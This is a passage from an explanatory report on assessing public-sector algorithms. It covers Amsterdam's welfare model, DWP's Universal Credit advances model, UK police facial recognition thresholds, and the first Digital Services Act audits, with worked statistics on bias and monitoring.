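In 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city's register lists the pilot as running from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives the dates as June to August.

The number of investigations rose during the pilot, and they were about as likely to find a problem as the ones caseworkers had started. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own measurements had shown that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

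Published accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the pilot applications. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old procedure, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, the design was seriously flawed, because applicants and economic conditions change from year to year. The city could have randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers and compared results for the same months.

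### What the pilot data explain

The training data probably explains the rise in investigations. A model trained on data in which half the cases merit investigation will give scores that are too high for a population where few do. Suppose the welfare office, with a base rate of 10%, used such a model. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. To adjust for the lower base rate, the office multiplies these odds by 0.1/0.9, which gives odds of 0.14. People at this cutoff would therefore have about a 12% chance of an error, not the 56% implied by the score.

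Amsterdam's scores were probably not off by that much, since the cases it flagged had problems about as often as those caseworkers had flagged. But they were off in the same direction, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversal of the bias is much harder to explain. A low cutoff adds wrong flags in every group, but it does not explain why more of them fell on women and Dutch applicants. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality when the city used the model on new applicants. However, the city never reweighted by sex, and that bias reversed too, so something else probably changed. The mix of applicants may have been different in 2023, or the staff who decided which flags were mistaken may have applied different standards.

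Some of the difference could even be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher would mean it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. That gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The same 22% difference would be clearer if the model wrongly flagged more people overall, but a pilot of this size can't produce precise estimates for several groups at once.

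Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual files, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, as Lighthouse Reports explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. When they re-ran parts of the original analysis, they couldn't reproduce the split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in the city's own bias report. Saving the data split and the exact model version would have taken almost no effort.

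Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Running it in the background during that time, while caseworkers made the decisions, could have distinguished between some of these explanations without exposing applicants to the model's mistakes.

### Finding the errors that nobody looked for

An agency that investigates only the cases its system flags learns nothing about the people the system did not flag, so a failing system can appear to work well.

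Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims in a year. The system flags 1,000, staff investigate them all, and 300 turn out to contain errors, a success rate of 30%. Staff then check a random 200 of the other 9,000 claims and find errors in 10, or 5%. If the rest are similar, the unflagged claims contain about 450 errors, so the system caught 300 of about 750, or 40%.

The estimate is rough because it rests on ten errors. A confidence interval suited to small counts runs from about 250 to 810 missed errors, so the system caught between 27% and 55% of errors. Checking 800 claims would roughly halve the width of the interval. Even the rough estimate is useful, because without the random checks the office couldn't have ruled out a catch rate of 5% or 95%.

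The sample also shows that the system does better than choosing claims at random. Of the claims it flags, 30% contain errors, four times the rate of about 7.5% among all claims.

Now suppose that a new kind of error, absent from the model's training data, spreads the following year. The system still flags 1,000 claims and 300 of them are still wrong, so the office's success rate remains at 30%. But errors among the unflagged claims have risen from 5% to 15%, so the share of all errors caught has fallen from 40% to 18%. The office would learn of this drop only from the random checks.

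Retraining only on investigated cases makes the problem worse. Almost all the new examples are people the model had already flagged, so they reinforce its old pattern. The random checks also help here, but the developers have to weight them properly. Each of the 200 checked claims represents 45 unflagged ones. If the developers count it as a single claim, the model will again learn from data in which suspicious claims are far overrepresented, as Amsterdam's model did.

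Random checks put people through a review when there is no reason to suspect them, so the check should be as light as possible and should not delay payment. The staff who carry it out should not know which claims the system flagged, or they may examine those more closely. A sample of 200 checks is too small to break down by group, so comparing groups would take several years of checks or a larger sample from the smaller groups.

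### What to record and when to reassess

None of this is possible unless the office keeps the right records from the first day. For every case, it should store the model version, the cutoff, the score and the inputs as they were at the time, because an applicant's address or income may change later. It should also record why staff opened the case (a flag, a random check or an outside tip), what they decided and why, how long the applicant waited, and whether an appeal changed the result. It should keep group data in a separate file that caseworkers can't open.

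How often to recompute the measures depends mainly on the number of cases. The welfare office flags 150 applications a year, or about 37 a quarter. A false discovery rate of 60% would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points each quarter, compared with 8 points over a full year. If the office reacted to every quarterly change, it would mostly be responding to random variation. It could instead calculate error rates by group once a year, and each month check the inputs and the share of applications flagged, which would quickly reveal problems such as a broken form.

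Some changes should lead to a new assessment before any results come in. The table suggests a set for the welfare office, with invented limits:

| What changes | What the office repeats |
|---|---|
| The model, the cutoff or the training data | Bias and robustness tests, with old and new versions on the same files |
| The application form or the document reader | Tests with damaged and missing inputs, by group |
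| Who applies, for example after another benefit closes | Error counts for the new applicants alone |
| What happens to people who are flagged | The whole assessment, including the choice of bias measure |
| The share flagged moves by more than a quarter | A check of the inputs, then of the cutoff |
| Random checks show the system catching under 30% of errors | A review of whether to retrain or suspend it |
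| Successful appeals cluster in one group or area | A reading of the files, then a measurement |

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, has a simpler retraining rule for its best-known model. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, the department retrains the model if performance falls significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. Both conditions depend on results, so the department would respond to a new group of applicants only after the model had produced poor or unfair results for them. The record doesn't define a significant fall. If any disparity triggered retraining, the department would have to keep retraining the model, because its analyses have repeatedly found disparities.

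Appeals and complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose the welfare office stops payments to 40 families in each of two neighbourhoods. In the north, 20 families appeal and 10 win. In the south, only 4 appeal and 3 win. The north has more successful appeals but the south has a higher success rate (75% against 50%), so it is unclear which neighbourhood the office treats worse. The office could find out by having an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. The number of overturned decisions is best treated as a minimum for the number of wrong ones, because many people with a good case never appeal.

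The office must also be able to connect an appeal with the flag that led to it. According to DWP's record, people can appeal a refused payment through the usual process, and there is no separate one for the model. The caseworker doesn't know that a referral came from the model, and the applicant presumably doesn't either, so nobody is likely to mention the model in a complaint. The department would have to make the link from its own logs.

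### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Since 2021–22, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to score these requests for fraud risk, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Staff review the high-risk requests and approve or refuse them. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

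The public first saw an assessment of the model's fairness through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the 11-page document from February 2024. The document reported statistically significant disparities, both in who was referred and in what happened next, for all four characteristics the department analysed: age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not analysed race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. It still concluded that it had "no immediate concerns" about discrimination, because a person makes every decision. It had blacked out the details, so readers couldn't tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse.

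Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project accused the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) of taking a "hurt first, fix later" approach. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". According to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias.

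It did so in July 2025. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. If someone had made several requests, the analysts picked one at random. They compared each group with the largest group on the share of requests that the model referred and the share of those referrals that staff then refused. They called a ratio "notable" if it fell outside 0.80 to 1.25, a version of the four-fifths rule.

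| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of refusals among referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
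| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference except the ratio of 0.97 is statistically significant. The ratio of 49 is for people aged 66 and over, who make up about 0.1% of the data. They can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits, an older benefit. Their higher referral rate may be a case of distribution shift, in which the model flags unusual but legitimate claims as suspicious. The ratio also means that the model referred at most about 2% of people aged 35 to 44, even if it referred everyone aged 66 and over.

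DWP judges fairness by whether the two ratios are "consistent". If the model refers a group more often and staff also refuse more of that group's referrals, the department takes this as a sign that the model is following the real pattern of fraud. On this basis, it accepted the results for younger claimants, couples and people with an illness. It found the model less effective than expected for claimants over 44, and decided to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

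The result for couples best shows the test's flaw. Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 single claimants and staff refuse 40% of those, so 12 referrals are mistaken. The published ratios then imply that it refers about 17 of every 1,000 couples and staff refuse only 10% of those, so 15 are mistaken. Couples would face more mistaken referrals than single people, and nine in ten of their referrals would be wrong. The department calls this outcome "good" because both ratios are below 1.

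The department also treats the refusal ratio as evidence of how common fraud is in each group. The ratio can't show this because it covers only requests that the model had already picked out. Fraud could be common but undetected among people the model rarely refers.

Whether the nationality result seems fair depends on the measure of fairness used, much as in the dispute over COMPAS. Staff refused nearly equal shares of the referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals, so a referral means about the same thing for both groups. But non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely to have a legitimate request referred. Either the model is following a real difference in fraud, or it is picking up on features that non-UK nationals share with fraudsters.

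A broader weakness is that the department could test only one protected characteristic, age. Claimants can answer questions about ethnicity and other traits, but fewer than 70% of those referred had done so, and DWP doesn't analyse data when the response rate is below that level. It could have published upper and lower bounds instead. DWP also said that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race. Amnesty International argued to the committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

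### The department's defence and its critics

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, partly because of its safeguards. Staff don't see the risk score, and the referrals they get include requests that the model rated as low-risk, so they can't assume that every case is suspicious. This is a real protection against overtrust in the model, which Computer Weekly had found missing from the 2024 analysis. The median legitimate request that the model refers is paid one day later than others, but almost half of these people could have waited much longer. The figure also leaves out anyone whom staff refused by mistake, and the assessment counts every refusal as a success for the model.

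The department also argues that the model is effective, because its referrals turn out to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random control sample. The assessment describes this sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample had been high-risk requests, the ratio could not have exceeded 2, so the department must have sampled the same fraction of each kind or adjusted the result afterwards. The same sample should also allow an estimate of how much fraud the model misses, overall and perhaps by group, but the assessment includes neither that estimate nor the sample size.

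In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official, Schofield, said that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. Instead, it uses wider statistics to estimate that fraud and error on advances come to between £0 and £60 million a year. The model has saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. If the true loss is near £60 million a year, the model stops less than 3% of what gets past the other controls. If it is near zero, the model may stop most of it. The department knows how to find out, since random sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

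Selman thinks the small savings raise doubts about whether the model is proportionate. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP did not disclose the model's cost when asked and withheld 17 fields of its transparency record to avoid helping fraudsters. That is a good reason to hide the features and the cutoff, but a weaker one for hiding the size of a control sample. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. A halt would have drawbacks too, since DWP required every applicant to attend an interview before the model existed.

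The 2025 assessment still seems to be the latest with published figures by group. In July 2026 the department wrote to MPs about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the Public Accounts Committee published the letter in September. In August the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed its inquiry. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information had given the IMA assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is weak reassurance, because the Latin American child-welfare model left out Indigenous status and still gave Indigenous children higher scores.

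In October an MP asked how many claims machine learning models had referred for investigation, with outcomes by protected characteristic. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That answer doesn't cover the advances model, which refers requests to staff for review, and it may not cover a newer model either. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims staff should check. Big Brother Watch says more than two million people will face these reviews by the end of the decade, so a disparity like the one for non-UK nationals would affect far more people there.

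## Deciding whether to deploy, change or stop the system

An organisation that has already paid for a system can find a reason to keep it after almost any assessment result. This is harder if it writes down before the assessment which results would lead it to launch, change or drop the system, and who will decide.

### Writing the decision rule before testing

The welfare office already has pass marks for its tests. A decision rule sets out what the office will do if the system misses one. For example, the office might agree not to launch if the system catches too few errors, but to launch and keep paper forms available if it fails only on phone photos.

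One named person should sign the decision and have the power to reverse it, preferably someone who isn't also responsible for the savings the system is meant to bring. The approval should cover one version, one purpose and a limited period, and include conditions of use, such as continuing payments during an investigation. Some conditions are technical. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested a live facial recognition system at three match thresholds, which set how similar two faces must be before the system reports a match. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the differences between groups were not statistically significant at the two higher thresholds. A police force could therefore forbid its officers from setting a lower threshold than these.

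The office must also compare the system with the process it would replace. These figures are invented:

| Investigations in a year | Caseworkers choose | System chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Find an error | 30 | 60 |
| Find nothing, applicant has limited command of the language | 20 | 35 |
| Find nothing, applicant is fluent | 100 | 55 |
| Total | 150 | 150 |

The system finds twice as many errors and spares 30 families a needless investigation. But needless investigations of people with limited command of the language rise from 20 to 35. A rule that no group may end up worse off would block the launch, while an official weighing the overall effect might approve it. The office could also have an interpreter phone these applicants before it opens an investigation, then count the needless investigations again.

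A stopping rule should specify a measure, a limit, a review date and what the office will do if it stops the system. Suppose the office reviews the false discovery rate after six months, when the system has flagged 75 people. The office expects a rate of 60%, compared with 80% for the caseworkers. If it stops the system at any rate above 65%, it has about a one in five chance of stopping a system that works as expected. If it sets the limit at 80%, it will more often than not keep a system whose underlying rate has risen to 80%, making it no better than the caseworkers. With a limit of 70%, the office would stop a system that works as expected about 4% of the time, and one that is no better than the caseworkers about 98% of the time.

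The limits should cover usefulness as well as harm. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's railways spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The error rate was very low, but the benefit is hard to see. British Transport Police had promised a full assessment to "review outcomes" and "inform future planning", but those aims are compatible with any decision.

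### Fixed thresholds or a judgement in each case

Outsiders can check whether a system meets a fixed threshold, and a manager under pressure can't easily dismiss the result. But people may focus on reaching the required number, as a Canadian department might if it looked for the one mitigation point that would lower its impact level. A threshold also encourages people to stop looking for problems once they have passed.

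The alternative is to judge in each case whether the harm is proportionate to the aim, considering how much the system contributes to that aim and whether a less harmful method could achieve it. This suits cases that differ. For example, a false match rate of 5% might be tolerable in a search for a missing child but unacceptable in a search for a shoplifter. However, the organisation usually makes the judgement itself, and it tends to know its own benefits in detail but the harm to others only vaguely. It can also easily reopen the judgement when the result is inconvenient.

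It is probably best to set a fixed minimum that nobody may trade away, and to use judgement once a system meets it. British police had the beginnings of such a minimum for about a month in 2024.

### What the tests of the police database found

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches of the Police National Database each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, from the German company Cognitec, returns a list of similar faces, which a trained operator and then an investigator check by eye. A false match can harm someone whose photograph is in the database, because the police may treat that person as a suspect.

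The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. NPL photographed them in custody style, with ordinary cameras and with phones, and added one portrait of each to about 180,000 real custody images. It then ran 3,513 searches to see how often the software found the right person. In another 3,914 searches, it removed the volunteer's own portrait, so any match was false. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned a match.

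| Match threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds slightly more of the right people but raises the overall false positive rate from 0.2% to 2.7%. The ratio between groups' false positive rates is a poor guide to which setting is worse. When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the rate for Black people goes from nearly 140 times the rate for white people to about four times, but the difference between the two rates grows from about 5 percentage points to 39.

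The ratio of 140 is also imprecise, because the 0.04% rate for white volunteers represents about one false match in roughly 1,600 searches. The gap itself is statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one this large in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but the software finds the right person for 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black volunteers. These misses leave crimes unsolved but don't put innocent people under suspicion.

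NPL's figures can't be applied directly to police work. The real database is about 100 times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike, and it contains a different mix of people. CCTV stills are also usually worse than the volunteers' photographs.

Who ends up on the list also depends on whom police search for. In NPL's calculation for a threshold of 0.70, white men make up 4% of the false top matches if police search for every group equally often, but 29% if police search for each group in proportion to its arrests. Even then, Black women make up 9% of the false top matches, although they account for about 1% of the arrests NPL used.

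NPL would call a system equitable if its performance doesn't differ between groups, or if any difference isn't statistically significant or has no real consequence for the people concerned. Statistical significance is a risky criterion, because a smaller test finds fewer significant differences. For example, at 0.85 NPL judged the gaps in false positives too small to be significant, but they might well have been significant in a test with 4,000 volunteers.

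### What the police did with the results

The Home Office received NPL's draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer from the policing minister (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports from the council's documents that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias but harmed "operational effectiveness".

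The forces based their complaint on the number of leads, but a lead is useful only if it is correct. If the higher threshold was 0.90 and police pictures were as clear as NPL's, the software would find 92% of the people who are in the database and produce no false matches. In that case, 14 leads per 100 searches would mean that about 15 of the searches were for someone in the database, so at least 41 of the 56 leads at the lower setting would have been false. Real police pictures are worse, so the higher threshold probably lost more genuine leads than this calculation implies. The police could have found out how many by following up a random sample of the lost leads before deciding.

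The Home Office and the police council refused to disclose the threshold in use. But the Home Office says that in tests at the police's threshold, the software found over 99% of the people it should have found. At 0.85 it found only 97.4%, so the police's threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities are large. The Home Office nevertheless described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

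The public learned of the results in December 2025, 21 months after the draft. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of them only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this late notice "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces said it was "more by luck than design" that no evidence of harm had emerged in any individual case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

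Evidence of possible harm came within weeks. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that his photograph was in the database because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Thames Valley Police told him that bias in the technology might have played a part, but an officer saw no need to raise the case for wider learning. The force denied that the arrest was unlawful and said that officers had compared the faces themselves. The arrest shows that this visual check, which the Home Office presents as the main safeguard, can fail, but one case can't establish that the software's bias was the cause.

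The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. NPL found settings at which it is accurate and shows no significant differences between groups. However, the Home Office says the police can later consider changing the settings "as a matter of operational policy", so they could repeat the reversal of 2024 with better software. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) whether the police must stay within the unbiased settings. Six days later, in answer to a separate question, Jones wrote that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The police had still not tested the new algorithm in operation.

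So someone is responsible for the decision, but they belong to the profession that wants the leads, and there is no published minimum. Ministers also asked the police inspectorate to look for wrongful arrests. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

### How organisations bend the duty to assess

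The police acted on their assessment, then reinterpreted the result in terms of their own mission. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst expects private firms to do much the same. Only the firm knows enough about its system to assess it, so a law requiring assessments has to leave the firm some discretion. The firm then translates the legal duty into the terms it already uses, such as cost, reputation and the risk of being sued.

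Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into American discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created diversity offices and training courses. These came to stand for compliance whether or not they reduced discrimination, and judges began to accept them as evidence that employers had complied. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An AI developer could likewise hire an ethics officer and complete every form without changing its product.

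Selbst argues that lawmakers should not dismiss assessments as useless just because the assessed firms control them, since firms can reinterpret a duty only where it is vague. Lawmakers could therefore specify which harms count and set minimum results, leaving firms discretion only above that level. However, firms may then come to see the regulator as an opponent and do no more than the minimum.

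Assessments also have two purposes: getting developers to design better systems, and producing information for regulators and the public. Selbst thinks company incentives threaten the first much more than the second. Assessments improve design only in organisations that already want to improve it, but they can produce useful information whatever a firm's motive, and without every firm's cooperation. Good practice might also spread as firms copy one another, though Selbst admits this may be too optimistic. He regards assessments as a step towards stronger rules, and accepts that lawmakers may be right to skip this step for especially dangerous technologies such as facial recognition.

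The police case supports his view of information, with a large reservation. The regulator, Parliament and journalists could use NPL's figures to challenge the police, but only after the Home Office had published them. A duty to assess therefore needs to include a date for publishing the results. His minimum standards would also have helped, because a binding threshold would have stayed in place despite the forces' complaints. They wouldn't prevent every evasion, because a firm that can't reinterpret a number can still choose a test that makes its system look good.

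### How often assessments change a project

There seem to be no reliable figures on how often impact assessments change or stop a project, even in environmental law, which has required them for more than 50 years. The US Supreme Court held in 1980 that the environmental statute is essentially procedural, so an agency must study the harm but may then go ahead. Selbst cites a review of social impact assessments, which companies use for projects such as mines. The review found that people see these assessments at best as a way to make small improvements and at worst as a way to make a project look legitimate.

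The ICO's audits of facial recognition at five police forces come closest to a count of changes made. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part. This figure counts recommendations accepted, so a follow-up audit would have to establish how many the forces carried out.

Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a live pilot, while the Department for Work and Pensions kept its model and decided to retrain it, and the police made a change and then undid it. These cases are well known because someone published the details, so they can't show what usually happens.

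Public records could also miss the assessments that worked best. Canadian departments publish the version they complete just before a system goes live, so a project dropped because of the design-stage questionnaire would not appear. Governments could fix this cheaply by publishing both versions and a list of every project assessed, noting whether the department launched, changed or dropped it and which finding led to that decision.

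## Written assessments, measured results and how outsiders can check them

Readers of a published assessment usually have to take its main claims on trust. An organisation can answer every question on a form without making a testable claim, or publish an exact figure without explaining what data it was computed on. Canada's employment department answered every question about its benefits model, but the only performance figure it gave, 90% accuracy, could mean two different things.

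In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 tools, most of them online questionnaires, that help developers compare a system with the AI Act. Two of the tools give a compliance score. One bases it on the user's own answers and the other on a comparison of documents with the Act, so a system can score well without passing any test. Ten of the 12 cover the rules on whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five cover each of the duties that require evidence, such as record-keeping and accuracy.

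### Making a claim testable

Suppose the welfare office writes, "The system was tested for bias." An outsider can't check this until the office adds seven details (the figures are invented):

| Detail | What the office adds | What an outsider can then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2.1, with a cutoff of 0.62 | Does the office still use this version and cutoff? |
| Data | All 2,000 applications it received, none of them used in training, with every file checked by staff | Did anyone leave applications out? |
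| Period | January 2024 to December 2025 | Has the form changed since? |
| Groups | 400 applicants who asked for an interpreter or a translated letter, and 1,600 others | Who is in the wrong group, and which groups are missing? |
| Metric | False positive rate: 54 of 360 (15%) against 144 of 1,440 (10%) | Is this the right measure for an investigation? |
| Interval | A gap of 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 9 | Could the true gap be much larger? |
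| Pass mark | A gap of at most 6 points, published in January 2026, before the test | Did the office keep to its own limit? |

The office passes, since 5 is less than 6. But the interval extends to 9, so a critic can reply that the office hasn't ruled out a gap above its limit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) suggests treating an audit as a statistical test, in which someone has to choose a starting presumption, much as a court does. If the law presumes that the system complies, the critic has to show that the gap exceeds 6 points and can't do so with these data, so the office passes. If the law presumes that the system doesn't comply, the office has to show that the gap is below 6 points and can't do that either, so it fails. A rule with a pass mark should therefore also state who has to prove what.

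### What AI developers report

Developers of general-purpose AI models rarely give this much detail. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each one from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A score of 0 meant no mention of the subject, 1 meant a vague mention such as "The system was tested for bias", 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the test properly.

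Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. Much of the gap comes from subjects developers don't mention, because a developer gets 0 for each of these, while an outside study seems to be scored only on the subjects it evaluates. The study's tables imply that release reports averaged about 1.7 on the subjects they did cover, so developers still explain their tests less fully than outsiders do.

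| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

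The last row shows the limit of outside testing. Anyone with access to a chatbot can count its hateful answers, but only the developer knows how many moderators it hired, where it hired them and what it paid them. Emissions are also difficult to estimate from outside, since the estimates depend on details such as the data centre's location.

The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Bias reporting also fell, although it recovered in the last quarter studied. Each quarterly average covers only 4 to 22 models, so a single company can shift it. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".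 If that is typical, voluntary reporting will probably remain limited on subjects that customers don't ask about.

The scores measure how fully a report describes a test, so a full description of a bad test can earn a 3. The researchers stopped collecting reports in October 2025, so the study doesn't cover the newest models.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The comparison covers three duties:

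| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show no advertising based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of European Commission proceedings |
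| Allow no advertising that uses profiling based on sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive traits | Noted that contracts make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the platform blocks forbidden keywords |

So the auditors checked different things under the same legal duty. Comparing recommendations before and after a change of settings is a real test, but EY didn't report how much YouTube's recommendations changed. Facebook and Instagram treat a 13-year-old who claims to be 30 as an adult. Blocking keywords doesn't stop advertisers from reaching people with an illness through the videos those people watch.

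TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence. The other platforms passed, although their auditors had published little more evidence. If regulators accept this pattern, auditors have a reason not to disclose their doubts. However, Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports by two firms, and the confidential annexes may contain better evidence.

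The auditors relied on methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These methods work for an approval process that rarely changes, but recommendation systems keep learning from new data. A platform's explanations to its users can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts with "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented on anything.

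One proposal is to add behavioural tests, in which automated accounts use the platform as people would. To test the rule on minors, auditors could create one set of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, with the same interests, and run them for up to an hour a day over 20 days. They would then count the advertisements that match each account's interests.

This would be better evidence than a check of the settings page, but the proposed way of reading the results is flawed. Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the teenage accounts see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adult ones. A test with only a few accounts would often miss a real difference, so a small audit would tend to conclude that every platform profiles minors. A better test would add teenage accounts with no consistent interests. If teenagers who watch gaming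 videos see more gaming advertisements than these accounts do, the platform is probably profiling them.

### Independence and criteria

The platforms chose and paid these auditors. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it, and "third-party" if it doesn't. Regulators, journalists and charities can all be third-party auditors. A hired auditor usually gets more access than a journalist, who may never see the system, but it may depend on the audited organisation for next year's contract. The Digital Services Act limits this dependence by barring a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, though the two can still become close in that time.

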